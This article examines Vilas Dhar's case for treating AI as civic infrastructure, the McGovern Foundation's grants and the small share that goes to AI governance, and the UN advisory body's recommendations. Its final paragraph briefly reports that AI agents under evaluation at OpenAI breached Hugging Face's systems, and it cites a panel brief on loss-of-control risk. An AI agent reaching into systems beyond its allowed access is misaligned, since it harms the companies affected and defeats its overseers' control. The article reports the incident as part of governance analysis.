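# Vilas Dhar on public-interest AI and philanthropy for AI governance

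## Who is Vilas Dhar, and what does he mean by public-interest AI?

Vilas Dhar is an American lawyer and computer scientist who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private foundation in Boston with an endowment of about $1.5 billion. He also advises governments and international bodies, and sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. He argues for public-interest AI, which his foundation calls "AI for public purpose". This is artificial intelligence that people build, fund or govern to serve public needs rather than mainly commercial ones. His central claim is that societies should treat AI as civic infrastructure, answerable to the public as a water system or road network is.

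### Career

Dhar earned bachelor's degrees in biomedical engineering and computer science at the University of Illinois, a law degree at New York University and, in 2016, a master's in public administration at the Harvard Kennedy School. He and his brother founded a public-interest law firm in Boston, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How A.I. Could Solve Humanity’s Biggest Problems* (2024). He also led the Next Mile Project, a Boston incubator for nonprofits. *Vilas Dhar*, a profile by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that philanthropists paid for the incubator to provide tailored services, drawing on private-sector expertise, to organisations working for social change. A buyer the profile does not name acquired the incubator in January 2017.

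Dhar then became the foundation's first president. Its money came from the late Patrick J. McGovern, who founded *Computerworld*, *Macworld* and *PCWorld* and built the publishing company International Data Group (IDG) around such titles. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's count of the foundation's data-science grants starts in 2017, while Dhar said in January 2024 that the foundation was about five years old.

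In interviews, Dhar often says that he has worked on AI for 25 years. The Stanford profile lists no research post and describes a career mostly in law, support for nonprofits, and investing. His argument about AI is largely a lawyer's argument about who is accountable to whom, and he says fairly little about how the models work.

### From product to infrastructure

Dhar gives the fullest version of the argument in an undated interview with Imminent, the research centre of the translation company Translated. He says that people usually describe AI as a product or an innovation, and that this leaves the courts to deal with any harm it causes and the market to correct it if it works badly. Nobody has a duty to ask beforehand what it will do to people. He calls this the default case.

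Dhar thinks that if we called AI infrastructure, it would inherit the obligations that come with the name. We already take for granted that water systems should be publicly accountable, that electrical systems should meet safety standards, and that the communities a road connects should have a say in its design. This can be read as a claim about the burden of proof. If a scoring system counted as infrastructure, a city that wanted to install one without a hearing would have to explain why, whereas today a resident who wants a hearing has to explain why there should be one.

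The first step of this argument is too quick, because calling AI a product doesn't by itself leave harm to the courts. Medicines, cars and aircraft are products, and regulators set standards for all of them before anyone gets hurt. Someone who only wanted safety standards for AI could get them from ordinary product regulation. The infrastructure label adds a say for the people affected and an expectation that the state will help to pay. Those two additions go beyond the usual case for regulating AI.

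In Politico's *5 Questions for Vilas Dhar*, Dhar asks what would happen if communities became the "architects and owners" of technology, rather than consumers of what a few companies build. He thinks this would take investment in computing capacity, data and, above all, talent. In *Vilas Dhar on Transforming Power Through AI*, an August 2023 essay for the Rockefeller Foundation, he defines ownership to include influence over how a technology is governed. By that definition, a farmers' cooperative that holds the rights to its own crop model is an owner, and so is a town whose residents can stop the school district from buying someone else's model, though the town's kind of ownership costs far less.

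His most concrete proposals are of the cheaper kind, which don't require a community to own chips. In *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs*, an article for TIME, Dhar (2026) asks for a public hearing before a school district buys a grading algorithm, and for people to have the right to know when a model was used to judge them and to appeal. He also wants the public to be able to review government decisions about the most advanced models, and wants public buyers to ask who benefits from a system, who is exposed to it and who can challenge the outcome.

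Dhar told Imminent that regulation often means limiting the worst excesses of a few technology companies, and that he would like governments to use public financing, research funding and social policy as well. In *Future of AI is a governance question, not a technology race*, a February 2026 interview with Jeelani for the Indian newspaper Mint, he urged India to create a "public AI stack" with public investment and ownership. A stack is a set of shared layers, such as computing power, data and models, on which other people can build. In *Call for 'moral courage' as AI expert charts road ahead*, a 2025 interview with Context, he gave two examples of governments building shared AI. Chile's government worked with regional partners on an open-source Spanish language model that anyone can use for free. India is building its own open-source models and leaving private firms to make products on top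 of them, much as it did with its digital identity and payment systems.

Dhar's case for public-interest AI rests partly on a prediction about what will happen without it. He says governments have always rationed because needs exceed resources, and that AI might greatly loosen that constraint. Who gains is then a matter of choice. An employer can use AI to double output with the same staff, or to get the same output from half of them, and he told Jeelani that markets focused on short-term profit will mostly lead employers to do the latter. He gives no argument for this prediction. If competition spread the gains widely without help, the case for public financing would be much weaker, though the case for hearings and appeals would still hold.

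### Agency, "agentic" systems and "ethical AI"

Technology companies call a system "agentic" when it carries out tasks with several steps without waiting for instructions. Dhar told Politico that the term was overhyped and that people have begun to confuse it with agency, which he sees as belonging to humans. By agency he means a person's ability to express her interests in the world and, in his wider usage, to shape the systems that affect her. In his view, an agentic system can do a task, but it has no compassion and does nothing to protect the user's own idea of a just world.

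The complaint about hype is dated now that agents have improved, but the distinction never depended on it. If a flawless agent handled benefit claims, claimants who could once argue with a clerk would get correct answers that nobody would discuss with them. They would lose some agency even though the service had improved. Dhar can therefore test a system by what the people affected can still do once it is in place, which is a separate question from whether it is accurate.

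Dhar similarly told Imminent that there is no such thing as ethical AI, because ethics is something people do when they weigh moral choices. He doesn't quite keep to this. The same answer mentions "unethical systems", and *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's announcement of its 2025 grants, describes one grant as paying for "ethical AI tooling". Presumably both phrases are shorthand for how people designed the systems. In practice, he objects to companies building a model, putting an application on top, running the result past an auditor and calling it responsible. He says this never works in engineering, and that responsibility must lie with the people who design the system. For that he wants changes in how schools and universities teach engineers, mandates on companies, and some way to enforce both.

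He would have engineers answer these questions before they write any code or start a training run:

- Whom will the model affect?
- What will it do to the human setting it enters, as well as the technical one?
- Have the people who will use it, benefit from it or be its targets had their say?
- Can the designers deal with unexpected bias, and with results that are technically correct but socially wrong?
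- Is there a way for somebody to question the system's decisions?

### The questions applied to an Argentine court tool

Dhar's own example is DataGénero, an Argentine organisation that collects data on gender-based violence and that his foundation funds. Its tool, AymurAI, addresses a problem with court records. Courts regularly rule on domestic and sexual violence, but the details are scattered across documents, so nobody can count them, and the records have often omitted the victim's gender.

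Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Argentina*, a survey of AI in the country's justice system, describes a working day with AymurAI. A court employee opens the program and loads the rulings that the judge signed the day before. AymurAI processes them one at a time, picks out names, addresses and similar items, and proposes a neutral label for each, so that the address of a crime scene becomes "address". The employee accepts or rejects every proposal and adds whatever the program missed. IRCAI's *AymurAI* explains that the program uses named entity recognition, which finds and classifies particular kinds of words, along with fixed search patterns. What the program finds goes into a database without interpretation.

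The tool mainly affects victims, since an address it misses could become public. The designers took this risk seriously. KTH's *When data makes a difference* (2025) reports that sensitive data never leave the court building and that the program never uses the internet. In *Latin American women drive change in AI algorithms* (2025), an article by the news site SciDev.Net, DataGénero co-founder Ivana Feldfeber says that the tool "does not solve violence" but helps to make it visible, so that governments and civil society can act.

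The third question has only a partial answer. DataGénero built AymurAI with Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires, which has had an open-data policy since 2016. The court's staff, who use the tool, had a say in it and find it easy to use. Neither KTH nor the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice mentions victims or defendants, whose lives the rulings describe, as co-designers.

The tool's main weakness is bias. In the notes to its code, DataGénero warned early on that it had trained the model on rulings from one Argentine criminal court and that the result might not work under other legal systems. The tool has since spread to seven of Argentina's 23 provinces, and to Chile and Costa Rica, and its data now cover more than 10,000 rulings. Training on more courts' documents could fix the problem of working under other legal systems, but it would not fix a subtler one. The tool focuses on cases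 that judges themselves have identified as gender-based violence, so if a judge tends not to see such violence, her cases may be missing from the data that should reveal the tendency. The team also enters other violent crimes for comparison, which helps somewhat.

The last question, about challenging decisions, is easy to answer because AymurAI doesn't make any decisions. A person checks each label. Outsiders can read all of the code but not the training data, though A+ Alliance's *Aymur AI* says the team offers a synthetic substitute for that data.

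Dhar claims more for AymurAI than this. He told Imminent that it helps judges manage their caseloads, and added that long waits for justice are no longer inevitable. The Oxford survey lists AymurAI under case management, but describes it anonymising and publishing data, and reports faster cases only for other systems. PROMETEA, which Buenos Aires prosecutors use to draft documents, cut the time to resolve cases that need a trial from 167 days to 38. A separate program in Río Negro province cut the time for tax foreclosures from about 6.5 working days to 2.9. In 2024, DataGénero set out to learn what AymurAI itself changes in a court, through interviews and observation in Criminal Courts 10 and 14.

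The example shows that a small team can answer the questions well when it knows who its users are and leaves every decision to a person. Most cases are much harder. A general-purpose model will affect nearly everybody, in ways its makers can't list before the training run. Feldfeber's complaint about Argentina's court guidelines also applies to Dhar's questions. She says a guideline may require anonymisation without explaining how to do it safely, and she wants operating procedures.

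### When the government runs the system

Dhar gives two warnings alongside the Argentine example. One is about automatic sentencing, which leaves a defendant with no human judge to ask why he got his sentence. The other is about scoring systems that decide who gets food assistance or fair housing, with no framework for holding anyone accountable. He names no court or agency in either case, so readers can't verify the examples.

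Argentina has similar cases that are easier to check. Several provinces have adopted rules for generative AI in their courts, all of which forbid judges to delegate decisions to it. PROMETEA comes closer to delegation. By the time of the Oxford survey, it had produced 33 suggested rulings, all of which were approved. Prosecutors must review its findings but don't have to disclose that they used it. A person affected by a ruling would have no reason to suspect that a machine wrote the first draft, and Dhar's right to know would change that.

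From 2019 to 2022, the city of Buenos Aires used facial recognition to compare live camera footage, including from the underground and the three main railway stations, with a national list of fugitives. A court suspended the system in April 2022 over allegations that officials had used it for unauthorised searches. That September, a court ruled that the conditions of its use were unconstitutional. The city's Court of Appeals agreed in 2023, citing privacy, the presumption of innocence and non-discrimination.

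This case partly supports Dhar's argument and partly counts against it. He tends to treat litigation as the thing that fails, but here it resolved the problem using rights that were already in the constitution. However, the litigation took about three years, in a network that carries more than 1.3 million passengers a day, and a hearing beforehand might have avoided it. The operator was also a government, which shows that public control of a system doesn't guarantee that the system is accountable to the public. Dhar agrees, and told Imminent that governments using AI without public accountability gain power to watch their citizens.

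### Private owners

Water systems and roads usually have a public owner, or a private operator whose licence the state can revoke. Private companies own the leading AI models. Can these models be civic infrastructure if the public neither owns nor licenses them?

Dhar's best reply is that ownership isn't the point. He compares what he wants to zoning laws and environmental regulation, which bind private owners without taking their property. This is coherent and fits his proposals in TIME, but it is in tension with his talk of communities as owners, especially since he also concedes to Imminent that it would be unrealistic to expect the public sector to innovate at the speed and scale of private companies. Together, his remarks suggest a division of labour in which companies keep building the most advanced models under public rules, while governments and communities pay for open models and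 tools that serve needs the market neglects. The public would still rent the best systems, though the TIME article warns against "rented capacity" sold back to the public by a few firms.

Events in June 2026 make the licensing half of the objection look weaker. The columnist Zakaria recounts in *AI is too important to govern by grudge* that the US government in effect forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced model from the market, reportedly giving it about 90 minutes to comply. The government had power over private models but lacked settled rules for using it. Dhar makes a similar complaint about the executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on June 2. He objects that officials test models in secret with the companies that made them, and that the order provides for no hearing, no comment period and no right that a citizen could enforce.

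Dhar admits that his framing is "genuinely uncomfortable". Governments would have to build the technical capacity to run such a system, and companies would have to accept a higher authority and the costs that come with it. He adds that civic infrastructure needn't be the only model. That makes his claim more modest and easier to defend, but it doesn't explain why a company with direct access to rule-makers would accept that authority and its costs.

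### The objection from institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, pose a more radical challenge. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that bodies such as courts, universities and the press stay legitimate through transparency, cooperation and accountability, all of which depend on people dealing with one another. They argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people, and they call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". According to Stanford CIS's summary of their argument, *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, the damage in most instances comes from AI that works exactly as intended rather than from misuse.

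If that's correct, calling AI "civic infrastructure" is close to a contradiction, because AI would destroy what it is supposed to support. It also challenges Dhar's recurring assumption that people decide what AI does. Asked about jobs, he told Jeelani that the choice between replacing workers and strengthening them is "human, not technological". Hartzog and Silbey think the technology already determines much of the outcome.

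Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires the article but wants the word "generative" in its title, because its argument applies to current approaches, not every possible kind of AI. A reviewer for the law site Jotwell thinks that even someone unenthusiastic about AI may find a lot to disagree with in it. The article leaves room for Dhar's position, since its closing warning, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), is about what happens "without rules" to limit the spread of AI, and Dhar is asking for rules. He also shares some of the article's concerns, writing in TIME that people will increasingly receive judgments with no way to see how a system reached them.

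AymurAI modestly supports his view. It makes a court more transparent without interfering with the judge's expertise, but it manages this by doing a narrow job. It copies out what a ruling contains and generates no text of its own, so it is fairly different from the systems that worry Hartzog and Silbey most. That may change, because the foundation's 2025 grant of $250,000 to DataGénero pays for adding local language models to the tool. A language model can produce a plausible detail that isn't in the ruling, and the employee who now checks labels would have to catch that too.

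## What does the foundation pay for, and how much of it concerns AI governance?

The grant to DataGénero is one of 149 that the foundation announced for 2025. Most of the others also help an organisation use AI on a problem it already works on. About an eighth of the money goes to groups that try to change how governments and companies handle AI itself.

### Scale

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced $73.5 million for 144 organisations in *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), and $75.8 million across 149 grants a year later. Both figures include more than grants. The 149 grants on the 2025 list add up to $63.4 million, and the foundation calls the $75.8 million "charitable spend".

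ProPublica's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, a page of the foundation's tax filings, shows $73.4 million in charitable disbursements in 2024. Grantable's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, which draws on the same filings, shows $66.2 million in grants. Most of the difference is presumably staff and other running costs. The published lists also omit some grants. Fidelity Charitable and the Boston Foundation were among the largest recipients in 2024, at about $1.1 million or more each, but neither is on that year's list.

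How does this compare with the endowment? US law requires a private foundation to distribute roughly 5% of its investments every year. Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* explains the sum. The foundation takes the average value of its investments over twelve months, subtracts 1.5% for cash, multiplies the rest by 5%, and then subtracts the tax it paid on investment income. Grants count towards the minimum, and so do reasonable administrative costs and the cost of the foundation's own charitable work. Grantable gives both sides of the comparison:

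| Year | Legal minimum | Amount distributed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $74.9 million | $73.7 million |
| 2023 | $70.4 million | $73.7 million |
| 2024 | $73.8 million | $73.4 million |

The two small shortfalls don't break the law, because a foundation has an extra year to catch up and can carry a surplus forward for five years. Over the three years, the foundation distributed $220.8 million, less than 1% above the minimum of $219.1 million.

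The size of the programme is weak evidence of how urgent Dhar thinks AI is. In the 2024 announcement he said that "the stakes couldn't be higher" and that choices made today will shape the future of society. Yet the foundation pays out about what the law requires of any foundation its size, and its assets grew by roughly $52 million that year. That rate is sensible for an institution that intends to last, but if the next few years are decisive, there is a good case for spending faster now and having less later.

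The foundation also says it has made $500 million in grants over the past decade, which it says makes it one of the largest supporters of public-purpose AI. Its filings make this doubtful. It disbursed about $338 million, including costs, from July 2017 to the end of 2024, and adding the whole 2025 headline figure brings the total to only $413 million. The total reaches $500 million only if it includes the year to June 2017, when the foundation disbursed $217 million. Impala's fundraising database entry *THE PATRICK J MCGOVERN FOUNDATION INC* lists $236 million for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), or 45% of the total. MIT houses the McGovern Institute for Brain Research, which the foundation supports, so much of the 2017 money probably went to neuroscience. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's January 2024 figure of $411 million for data science since 2017 has the same problem.

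Spending on the present scale is recent. The foundation disbursed $14.1 million in the year to June 2019, $43.1 million in 2021 and $73.7 million in 2022, and the figure has hardly moved since. The 2021 filing is the first to list Dhar as president. (Filings from before 2018 give that title to a trustee, Elizabeth McGovern, so he is the first president only of the foundation in its present form.)

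### Engineers and Fund.AI

The foundation also employs technical staff, who advise nonprofits on managing data, testing models, assessing risks and adapting their organisations. Dhar reasons that a single nonprofit can't hire a data-science team, but a foundation can hire one and share it among its grantees. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the arrangement was "kind of like a tech company wholly owned by a philanthropy".

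Its first product helped newsrooms reuse their investigative reporting. A later one, Grant Guardian, is a modest use of AI that reviews the finances of organisations applying for grants. Each funder normally has its own form, so a nonprofit has to type the same figures into every one. With Grant Guardian, it submits the financial documents it already has, and each funder gets an analysis.

The foundation uses Fund.AI, a meeting for funders, to try to influence how other funders spend their money. It runs the meeting with Fast Forward, a nonprofit that supports technology charities and received $500,000 from the foundation in both 2024 and 2025. At the October 2025 meeting, participants arranged themselves around the room on a scale of one to ten by their knowledge of AI, then discussed what was holding them back. They also attended workshops and heard from nonprofits that build AI tools.

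The foundation says Fund.AI gathered more than 150 foundations and "unlocked tens of millions" in new investment. Fast Forward's *Five Big Ideas from Fund.AI* (2025) instead counts "150+ bold thinkers and builders", which seems to mean people rather than foundations. The foundation doesn't name the investments or explain how it knows the meeting caused them.

Governance is a small part of these events. Fast Forward's *You're Invited to Fund.AI Dublin* lists the programme for a five-hour meeting on 13 October 2026, with 45 minutes for governance, ethics and responsible deployment and 50 minutes for a session with staff from Anthropic and Google's philanthropic arm.

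### How much goes to governance?

The foundation's grants mostly fund work that uses AI as a tool. Open Climate Fix received $900,000 to forecast renewable energy for India's electricity grids. Jhpiego, a health nonprofit, received $700,000 to extend a system that scores the risks of HIV patients in Nigeria, and mRelief received $400,000 to help Americans claim food assistance. Another 18 grants, worth $6.1 million, mention AI literacy and pay for things like school lessons and training for journalists.

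The count below treats a grant as AI governance only if its stated purpose is AI policy, people's rights in relation to AI, accountability for AI, or the risks of AI. It excludes grants for general teaching about AI and grants for using AI, such as those that help human rights groups search case law with it.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | $1,000,000 | Foresight tools for policymakers |
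| Amnesty International | $750,000 | Automation in government; global AI advocacy |
| ACLU Foundation | $500,000 | AI policy and tests for online discrimination |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | $500,000 | AI Governance Lab |
| Common Sense Media | $500,000 | Risks of AI products for young people |
| HealthAI | $500,000 | Regulation of AI in health |
| St. Gallen Endowment | $425,000 | Data on AI regulation worldwide |
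| Institute for Security and Technology | $400,000 | Risks of large language models |
| Brookings Institution | $350,000 | AI Equity Lab |
| Open Data Charter | $320,000 | Open-data law for AI development |
| AI4All | $300,000 | Young people's views on AI governance |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | $300,000 | Fair and accountable AI policy |
| Lawyers Hub | $300,000 | Africa AI Policy Lab |
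| Blue Star Families | $250,000 | Foresight on AI and state power |
| Derechos Digitales | $250,000 | Regional training in AI governance |
| LAPIN | $250,000 | Indigenous voices in AI governance |
| Munich Security Conference | $250,000 | Foresight on AI and global security |
| Paris Peace Forum | $250,000 | AI and climate governance |
| TechTonic Justice | $250,000 | Low-income people's say over AI |
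| The Elders Foundation | $200,000 | Foresight on AI and multilateralism |
| Fundación Karisma | $200,000 | Governance of digital welfare |

That makes 21 grants worth $8.0 million, or 12.7% of the $63.4 million on the list. Three others could arguably be counted too. The Aspen Institute's $1.25 million, the largest grant of the year, is for public understanding of AI as well as policy debate. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies received $1 million to design AI centres for countries that lack them, which is mainly capacity-building. Thorn, a child-protection group, received $400,000 for safeguards against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Including all three raises the total to $10.7 million, or 16.9%.

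These figures come from one-line descriptions, so they could be too high or too low. A clinic's grant may pay for work on consent and oversight that its description leaves out. On the other hand, part of the ACLU's grant pays for testing, and the Paris Peace Forum also covers climate. Neither problem seems large enough to change the overall conclusion.

Dhar wants AI that serves needs the market neglects, and he wants the public to have power over AI that other people build. The foundation's money goes overwhelmingly to the first goal. Governance receives a small share because it gets few grants, though their average of $383,000 is not far below the $426,000 average for the whole list. This might still be the right balance, since building software is expensive and a policy group mostly needs salaries. But someone who knew the foundation only from Dhar's articles about hearings and appeals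 would probably misjudge what it does.

Four of the 21 grants, totaling $1.7 million, fund foresight, meaning structured thinking about possible futures. One of them went to Blue Star Families, a charity for military families, to convene experts on how AI will affect state power. The four groups based in Latin America and Africa (Derechos Digitales, Fundación Karisma, LAPIN and Lawyers Hub) received $1 million in total, the same amount as the Council on Foreign Relations.

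No grant on the list is explicitly for technical alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend and how to detect when they don't. The closest is a $400,000 grant to the Institute for Security and Technology "to evaluate and mitigate potential risks" from more advanced language models. The institute received the same amount for the same purpose in 2024. The work could include some technical testing, but the grant description emphasises cooperation across sectors.

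### Results

The two announcements report what the foundation spent and what it hoped for, but not what earlier grants achieved, and they cite no outside evaluation. They quote six people from outside the foundation, including a vice-president of the Aspen Institute and the UN's envoy for digital technologies. Five of the six speak for organisations that received money from the foundation in the same year, so their praise may be sincere but isn't much evidence of what the grants achieved.

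Renewals offer slightly better evidence. Of the 21 governance grants, 14 went to organisations that were also on the 2024 list. TechTonic Justice and LAPIN each rose from $100,000 to $250,000, while the Center for AI and Digital Policy fell from $500,000 to $300,000. Among the tool grants, Malaria No More's *IMACS Receives Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Grant* describes a third consecutive one-year award to a project on climate and health data. The foundation was presumably satisfied with the work it renewed. Renewals don't show whether the grants changed a law, a court or a patient's treatment, and an outside evaluator would need the foundation's help to find out.

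### Two joint pledges

Groups of US foundations have twice made large joint pledges on AI. The McGovern Foundation was not a founding member of either.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first on 1 November 2023. Ten foundations committed more than $200 million: Packard, Democracy Fund, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Open Society and Wallace Global Fund. They agreed to aligned grantmaking, in which each makes its own grants towards shared aims. These were to protect democracy and rights, use AI in the public interest, strengthen workers, hold AI companies accountable and support international rules. It is hard to tell how much of the money was new, because the Ford Foundation did not say what period the money covered and illustrated the pledge with work that the foundations already supported.

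The second, Humanity AI, began on 14 October 2025 with a promise of $500 million over five years. Six of the earlier ten (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard) joined Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. According to the MacArthur Foundation, it combines aligned grants with a pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages.

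The pooled fund announced its first grants on 12 May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the recipients of $8 million. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research group Data & Society. The project will start with discussions in public libraries about how communities can direct the use of AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call that summer.

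Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, or $10 million per founder. The McGovern Foundation's headline spending for 2025 was three-quarters of the coalition's yearly average, so its absence from the coalition is striking. Its governance grants, however, came to between $8.0 million and $10.7 million, about the same as one founder's average share. This comparison somewhat overstates Humanity AI's governance funding, because the coalition's priorities also include education and the arts.

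None of the announcements explains why the McGovern Foundation stayed out of Humanity AI. The foundation's December 2025 announcement, made two months after the coalition launched, doesn't mention it. The coalition invited more funders from the start, but the May 2026 announcement names only the original ten. Disagreement about whom to fund seems an unlikely reason. Both the foundation and the coalition have funded the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Council on Foreign Relations, and the foundation gave $250,000 in 2024 to TechEquity, another of Humanity AI's first grantees.

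The foundation does join other efforts, some with the same partners. In 2024 it took part in a White House commitment on public interest technology with Ford, Siegel and Pivotal Ventures. It gave $1 million towards a National Science Foundation programme on responsible technology design, and another $1 million to help create a hub for open-source trust and safety software, which companies use to deal with abuse on their services. It also supported the UN's Global Digital Compact.

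### Should foundations shape AI policy?

Defenders of this kind of giving point to the power of AI companies. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, said at Humanity AI's launch that too much was at stake to leave the decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". A company can pay for lobbyists and research that suit it, and foundations can pay people to take the side of those who can't, such as a tenant rejected by an algorithm.

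They can point to the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, which studies and campaigns against harmful uses of AI, including facial recognition. It received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and other foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*. The McGovern Foundation added $250,000 in 2024. Eric Sears, who oversees MacArthur's AI grants, says grantees like these "caught the attention of policymakers". He is judging his own programme, but companies seem unlikely to have paid for this work.

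Dhar himself has made a version of the argument against funders' influence on the AI debate. In the same January 2024 interview, he complained that a small group worried about existential risk was "incredibly well-resourced" and had "taken over the public conversation". He called it the "Open Philanthropy crowd", after a large US funder. If it is wrong for a rich funder to steer the debate about AI, it is wrong whether or not we like the direction. Dhar doesn't offer a principle that would condemn Open Philanthropy's influence and permit his own foundation's.

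Many small grants to groups that disagree with each other may be healthier than a few large grants to groups that agree. The foundation's governance grants do fairly well by this standard. Recipients include a military families' charity, a civil liberties group and a Colombian digital rights organisation, which are unlikely to support all the same laws.

Its grants to public bodies are more troubling. In 2024 it gave $1.5 million to UNESCO for AI ethics and $500,000 to the OECD for an index that guides governments on AI policy, and in 2025 it gave $1 million to the UN's digital office. These bodies help write the rules or advise the people who do. By funding their work, a foundation can influence which questions they take up, even though nobody elected it. The sums are small next to what companies can spend, and without them the work might not happen. But that is an argument for governments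 to pay for it, and Dhar would presumably agree.

Foundations also support some of the journalists who might scrutinize them. The McGovern Foundation's 2025 list includes $400,000 for the AP Fund for Journalism to improve reporting on AI, and $150,000 for AI tools at ProPublica, which publishes the foundation's tax filings. The Chronicle of Philanthropy discloses support from Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. This funding doesn't show that any coverage is biased, but it makes the lack of outside evaluation a bigger concern.

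Dhar asks public buyers of AI who can challenge the outcome, a question that is awkward for his own foundation. Impala reports that the foundation accepts no unsolicited proposals, so a group it overlooks cannot apply and has no decision to appeal. An open call like Humanity AI's would be an easy improvement, even if it covered only the governance grants.

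## What did the UN advisory body propose, and what was Dhar's part in it?

Dhar also served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Secretary-General António Guterres convened it on 26 October 2023 for twelve months to recommend how countries should govern AI together. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from over 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity, so Dhar did not represent the McGovern Foundation. The body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report in September 2024.

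### Who was missing

In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted which countries had joined a sample of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a 2023 summit in Britain. Seven countries were party to all seven, and 118 were party to none.

The figure of seven is less striking than it sounds. The seven countries are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). No other country could have taken part in all the initiatives, because one of them was a statement by G7 ministers.

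The figure of 118 countries is better evidence. Those countries include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western states. The figure still measures signatures rather than influence, since a small country can sign a declaration that larger ones drafted.

### Seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What it would do |
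|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report every year on what AI can do, its opportunities and its risks, with extra reports when new risks appear |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year to compare rules and discuss serious incidents |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and of standards for testing AI, and find the gaps |
| Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs |
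| Global fund | Collect money and donated resources for countries that can't obtain computing power, data or models |
| Data framework | Set common principles for the data that developers train AI on, and draft model agreements for sharing it |
| AI office | Support the other six from inside the UN Secretariat and advise the Secretary-General |

The members designed these proposals to work together. The panel would give the dialogue its evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the UN's climate conferences. The fund would send money through the network to, say, a university team in Senegal that wants to adapt an open model to local crops but can't afford the computing time. The standards exchange would address inconsistent definitions. Standards bodies had issued more than 100 AI standards by 2024 without agreeing on what "fairness", "safety" or "transparency"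 meant.

None of the seven proposals could compel a company or government to act, and even incident reporting would be voluntary. Dhar wants people to have enforceable rights, such as a right to appeal against a model's judgment, and the proposed institutions are fairly weak by that standard. The members said they had kept the proposals light because large international institutions are hard to build.

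### Risk, and the agency the body didn't propose

The members considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it "currently". They added that if the risks became more acute, AI might need institutions with the authority to monitor, verify and enforce.

That decision fits their focus on near-term risks. They wrote that they didn't know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely. They called trying to list every AI risk "a fool's errand" and preferred to start from the people a system might hurt.

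They also commissioned a poll, the AI Risk Pulse. In May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries rated how concerned they were that AI's harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned overall. The figure was 78% for damage to information (such as disinformation), 75% for states' use of AI in armed conflict, and 74% for inequality. Fewer than half were that concerned about AI systems acting in unintended ways, including loss of human control.

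The poll is decent evidence of what this group of experts feared soonest, but weak evidence of which risk is largest. It covered the 18 months to November 2025, so an expert who expected humans to lose control of AI in 2030 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The organisers also drew up the invitation list largely from their own networks and those of the UN's technology envoy.

### Did AI need new UN institutions?

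In *Governing AI for Humanity*, a response to the interim report, Nordås (2024) wrote that she thought the UN's specialised agencies should work out the rules in their own fields, with WIPO handling intellectual property, for example. She wanted new institutions only after someone had gone through the issues one by one and found what the existing ones couldn't cover. She also thought it was premature to claim, as the interim report did, that AI's benefits were going mostly to a handful of states, companies and individuals, because early research suggested that AI helped the least experienced workers most.

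The final report was more careful on that last point, warning only that widening divides "could limit" the benefits to a few. On institutions, the members replied in effect that many UN agencies touch on AI but none has a mandate to cover all of it. One general-purpose model can give medical advice, reproduce a copyrighted song and tutor a child, and no single agency deals with all three. In The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*, the body's co-chairs add that a small central office would make it easier for everyone to cooperate.

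This reply is convincing for the panel and the office, but less so for the fund and the network, because Nordås is right that development banks and UN agencies already pay for infrastructure and skills. Her case also relied on a forecast that artificial general intelligence was "most likely decades away", which now looks doubtful.

### What governments set up

Later in September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel and a dialogue.

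The panel has 40 members and first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). It released a preliminary report on 1 July. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio warns in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that AI's capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

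Its first thematic brief followed in September and covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the kind of extra report on a new risk that the advisory body had asked for. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. If so, the advisory body's condition for reconsidering an agency may already be met.

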